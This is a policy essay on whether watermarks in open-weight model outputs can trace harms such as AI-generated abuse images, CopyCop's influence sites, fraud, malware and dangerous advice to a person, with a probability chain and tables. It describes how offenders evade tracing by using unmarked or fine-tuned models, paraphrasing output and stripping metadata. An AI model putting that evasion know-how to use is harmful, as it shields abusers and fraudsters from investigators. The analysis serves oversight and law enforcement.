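Evidence that is much too weak for a conviction can still be useful to police. The detector that was right in only 9% of its alarms still narrowed 100,000 texts to 1,098 while keeping 99 of the 100 marked ones, which would save a great deal of time for an analyst who could check each text in a few minutes. But the list would be a very poor basis for 1,098 arrests, or for demanding the private conversations of everyone on it.

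Firearm agencies already distinguish leads from proof of wrongdoing. The Justice Department calls matches from NIBIN, the national network of ballistic images, "investigative leads", and had counted more than 1,060,000 of them by December 2023. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* says that traces are meant to assist investigations and that "not all firearms traced are used in crime". A person's name in a trace report therefore doesn't prove that they did anything wrong.

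To turn a lead into proof, investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the original match. If a watermark search leads them to a suspect in an email fraud, running the same detector again adds almost nothing, because it will repeat any false match. Drafts of the email on the suspect's laptop or payments from the victims to the suspect's bank account would add much more. Either could support a conviction even if the court excluded the watermark evidence.

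## For which harms could a trace from an open-weight model be completed?

Police and researchers have identified people who apparently used open-weight models to do harm. In the best-documented cases, they used evidence from accounts, websites and seized computers, with no reported help from a watermark. A watermark could help only when the harm leaves a file that an examiner can test, and some harms leave only their effects.

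### Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent

The evidence that offenders use open-weight models is strongest for child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds and helps remove this material. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make it with AI. Offenders can run the models offline without filters and fine-tune them on pictures of a particular child. The charity's analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims.

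*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more available in 2025, but also that the total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The image counts don't separate images made with open-weight models from those made with hosted ones.

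These crimes usually leave a picture, and sometimes useful metadata. The Internet Watch Foundation says the metadata may list the model, the software and any LoRA, a small add-on that fine-tunes a model for a particular subject. A rare LoRA could be a better lead than a watermark, since it might point to the one forum where people exchanged it. But users can remove all of this metadata.

Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make sexual images of children who don't exist and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces an appeals court opinion that describes how police found him. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the message in October 2023 to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse cases. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home. Nobody had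 to work out the model from the pictures, because the sender had told the minor he used Stable Diffusion. Prosecutors quoted in 404 Media's *FBI Arrests Man for Generating AI Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* said Anderegg had also stored his prompts on his computer.

The charges of producing and sending the images were still pending when the court ruled on 25 August 2026. It upheld the dismissal of a separate possession charge because Supreme Court precedent protects having obscene material at home if it depicts no real child. Someone who makes such images and never shares them may leave no evidence outside the home. Under that ruling, they may also commit no federal possession offence, although making the images could still be a crime.

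When the images depict real people, a victim's complaint may start the case. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports the first sentence under a US law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. James Strahler of Ohio got 15 years in September 2026 for crimes against numerous victims, including women he harassed and boys from his community. A woman had told police that she and her mother received 31 calls and texts in nine days, and Strahler admitted to sending the material. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. Cole does not name the AI models, so the article is evidence only of how police catch such offenders.

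Police can also find many people at once through a distribution network. In Operation Cumberland in February 2025, authorities from 19 countries identified 273 suspects in a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse images, and arrested 25. Europol stressed that the case was difficult because some countries had no law against such images.

### Fraud and influence text

The best evidence on text written for influence operations comes from a Russian network called CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 websites that the network set up in 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets, political parties or fact-checkers. The security company judges that CopyCop likely wrote articles by running two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b on its own machines instead of a Western provider's.

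The websites left far more evidence than the articles did. The operators registered domains in batches on linked servers, and the researchers found 43 throwaway email addresses behind the French sites. One server in Russia almost certainly hosted both CopyCop sites and personal projects of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. A domain tied to Dougan had a login page for software that people use to chat with models on their own servers. Recorded Future concludes that Dougan very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

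If that is right, investigators identified a person and a sponsor without provider logs, which would have existed if CopyCop had used ChatGPT. A watermark in Llama could have supported the conclusion that CopyCop used that model, but every copy would have had the same watermark, so it would not have shown whose copy was used. Identifying someone in Moscow may not lead to an arrest, but the company recommends exposing such networks publicly, which doesn't require one.

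The evidence that open-weight models are used for fraud is weaker. The Cambodian scammers described earlier used ChatGPT. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* examines computers that run open-weight models through a program called Ollama and that anyone on the internet can access. About a third were on telecom or home networks. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that hackers could take over such machines to write spam, phishing messages or disinformation, but it does not count actual crimes.

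If criminals do use these machines, a successful trace could lead police to the computer's owner instead of the attacker. SecurityWeek quotes SentinelOne's observation that the victim pays for the electricity while the attacker gets the text. Investigators would probably do better to start with the email account that sent the message and the bank account that received the money.

### Malicious code

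Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This suggests that somebody wants to use such models, but doesn't establish that their code has harmed anyone. The LAMEHUG attack on Ukraine, described earlier, is firmer evidence. However, the malware used a hosted copy of an open-weight model, and the leads pointed to hijacked accounts and servers.

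The form in which code arrives limits what an examiner can test. A script is still text, so a watermark in its wording may survive. Most other programs are compiled into instructions for the processor, which removes comments, many names, and most of the token choices that carry a text watermark. An examiner can reconstruct readable code from the compiled program, but most of the wording will come from the reconstruction software.

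Investigators have another way to trace malware that uses a model while it runs. If the malware calls a model on a server, the server's owner may have a log. If the malware contains the model, investigators recover the weights too and can look for marks that never appear in ordinary output, such as planted answers to secret prompts. Those marks might identify the released model or one licensee's copy, but not the person who wrote the malware.

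### Dangerous advice

Suppose somebody asks a private copy of a model how to make a poison, reads the answer and follows it. Police may find the victim and the poison, but they won't find the text at the scene, and even a perfect watermark is useless unless someone recovers the text. Microstamping has the same problem with revolvers, which keep their cartridge cases after firing.

The text may still be on the user's computer, as Anderegg's prompts allegedly were. But before police can seize the computer, they have to identify a suspect from other evidence, perhaps purchases, fingerprints or witnesses. A saved conversation could then help prove what the suspect intended, though a user who saves nothing may leave no conversation to find.

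When advice harms the person who asked for it, for example by encouraging self-harm, nobody needs to find the user. The family may already have the computer, and a saved chat might show which model was used. The dispute would more likely be over who is responsible, since one company may have released the model and a stranger may have fine-tuned away its safeguards.

Casper and colleagues' concern about open-weight models is largely about what these models may soon be able to do. They cite estimates that the best ones trail closed models by 6 to 12 months, while developers of closed models report approaching critical risk thresholds. When the harm comes from a model's advice, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model may help more than marking its answers. In some studies, removing material about biological risks from the training data greatly reduced what models knew about those risks,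 but another study found one such attempt ineffective on gpt-oss.

### Six links from an output to a person

The National Academies committee multiplied the chances of each stage to estimate how often a gun database would produce a match. The same method works for a watermark trace from an open-weight model:

P(trace) = P(output recovered) × P(model marked) × P(mark survives changes to the model) × P(mark survives editing) × P(someone tests for it) × P(a record links it to a person)

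Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For a text from a model that somebody has fine-tuned and whose output somebody has paraphrased, one set of values gives:

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

The chance of a full trace is therefore about 0.5%. Only two of the values are measurements, and the other four are illustrative. Bakshi and colleagues detected OpenStamp in 70% of a Llama model's answers after instruction tuning and, in a separate experiment, in 91% of texts after paraphrasing. The 0.2 for marking is probably too high at present, because developers who publish only weights usually have no duty to mark them.

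The table changes one link at a time and leaves the other five as they are.

| Link | Starting value | Full trace if the value rises by 0.05 | Full trace if the link never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output recovered | 0.8 | 0.54% | 0.64% |
| Model marked | 0.2 | 0.64% | 2.5% |
| Mark survives changes to the model | 0.70 | 0.55% | 0.73% |
| Mark survives editing | 0.91 | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Someone tests for it | 0.5 | 0.56% | 1.0% |
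| A record links it to a person | 0.1 | 0.76% | 5.1% |

Because the factors are multiplied, adding a fixed amount to the smallest one raises the total most. A watermark that survived every edit and every change to the model would raise the total only to 0.8%, while persuading all developers to add today's imperfect marks would raise it to 2.5%. Better records would help even more, but they are the hardest improvement to get, because copies of a popular model are identical and a private user needs no account. Making detectors easy to use would help less but may be much cheaper.

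For dangerous advice, the first step, recovering the text, may be the least likely to succeed. If investigators recovered it in only 5% of cases, the chance of a full trace would fall to about 0.03%, with the other values unchanged.

The true detection rate for paraphrased text from a fine-tuned model is probably lower than 64%, the product of the two measured rates (0.70 × 0.91). Multiplying them assumes that fine-tuning and paraphrasing weaken the mark independently, but fine-tuning leaves many texts only just above the detection threshold, so paraphrasing should push more of them below it than it would for an unmodified model. The result also depends on the model. With Mistral-7B's corresponding rates of 45% and 79%, the full chain gives about 0.3%.

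If the record in the last link is the account that posted the text, police can go straight to that account without testing for a watermark. With the same illustrative values, that route succeeds 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, of the time, nearly 16 times as often as the full chain. The watermark is essential only when it leads to a record that police couldn't otherwise find, such as the name of the person who received one specially marked copy.

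### Careless and determined users

The 0.5% figure is for an imaginary average user, but real users differ in ways that affect several links at once. Somebody who deliberately chooses an unmarked model is also more likely to rewrite the output and post it from an account that can't be linked to them. These illustrative values show how much that matters:

| Link | Careless user | Determined user |
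|---|---|---|
| Output recovered | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model marked | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Mark survives changes to the model | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mark survives editing | 1 | 0.25 |
| Someone tests for it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A record links it to a person | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Full trace | 4% | 0.0004% |

The careless user runs a popular model without modifying it, copies the text unchanged and often posts it from a personal account. The two survival values for the determined user are within the range that researchers measured after fine-tuning and heavy paraphrasing. On these assumptions, a trace is 10,000 times as likely to succeed against the careless user as against the determined one.

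If each kind of user produced half of all harmful texts, about 2% of the texts would be traceable. Averaging the two columns and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.4%. Treating the links as independent can therefore understate how often tracing succeeds and hide that nearly all the successes would involve careless users.

Some offenders already choose their tools with tracing in mind. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen members of dark-web forums warn one another against cloud-based models because a company could keep their data and identify them. Some forums ban people who try to use such models for abuse images. The charity also says it cannot see much of this material because it is on offline computers and in encrypted networks. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent people who made mistakes. Anderegg, for example, allegedly ran the model privately but sent the results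 through Instagram and described how he had made them.

Some marks are hard to remove, even for determined users. Bakshi and colleagues tried replacing the layer that holds OpenStamp's mark and training a new one on 800 million tokens. The model's perplexity was still about 352, compared with 15 before the replacement, so its writing was practically useless. Ordinary fine-tuning on 60 million tokens weakened the mark with much less trouble. Downloading an existing unmarked model is still easier, and those models will remain available even if every future release has a mark.

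Somebody who produces hundreds of harmful texts, each with a 0.5% chance of being traced, may still never be caught, because some links don't fail separately for each text. If the user's model has no mark, none of its texts has one, and if no record leads to the user, producing more texts won't create one. If those two links are fixed for each user, then with the values in the first example, even unlimited texts could not raise the chance above 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. A prolific user has more chances to slip up, but those slips will often be in email accounts, payments or websites.

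### The case for pursuing rare leads

Supporters of tracing can fairly object that completing 0.5% of traces still matters. Among 100,000 fraudulent emails from open-weight models, the first example would yield about 510 links to a person. It would also identify the model for about 5,100 emails, because stopping at the model skips the step most likely to fail. Investigators would test 40,000 emails, of which 32,000 would have no mark, so a 1% false-positive rate would add about 320 false matches. Police could manage these numbers if they treated each match as a lead. But the calculation assumes that all the emails came from AI. In an ordinary inbox, far more emails would have no mark, and false matches could easily outnumber genuine ones.

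Knowing only the model can also change what investigators do next. If CopyCop runs its own copies of Llama, asking AI companies to close accounts won't stop its articles, so it makes more sense to target its domains and servers. A developer who learns that people are misusing its model could change the safeguards or training data in the next release, but that wouldn't change the copies people already have.

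For child abuse images, even a reliable sign that AI made the picture would be valuable. The Internet Watch Foundation says separating synthetic images from photographs takes investigators a lot of time and can delay help for children in immediate danger. Its analysts record an image as AI-generated only when the source or metadata indicates it, so they probably count some synthetic images as photographs. A watermark that remained after someone stripped the metadata could help decide which images to investigate first.

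Investigators would have to use that sign carefully. An AI image may show a real child's face, or an offender may have made it by altering a photograph of real abuse. Someone could also add a forged mark to a genuine photograph, hoping police would set it aside. Police could reasonably give a marked image lower priority, but they shouldn't stop looking for a victim because of the mark.
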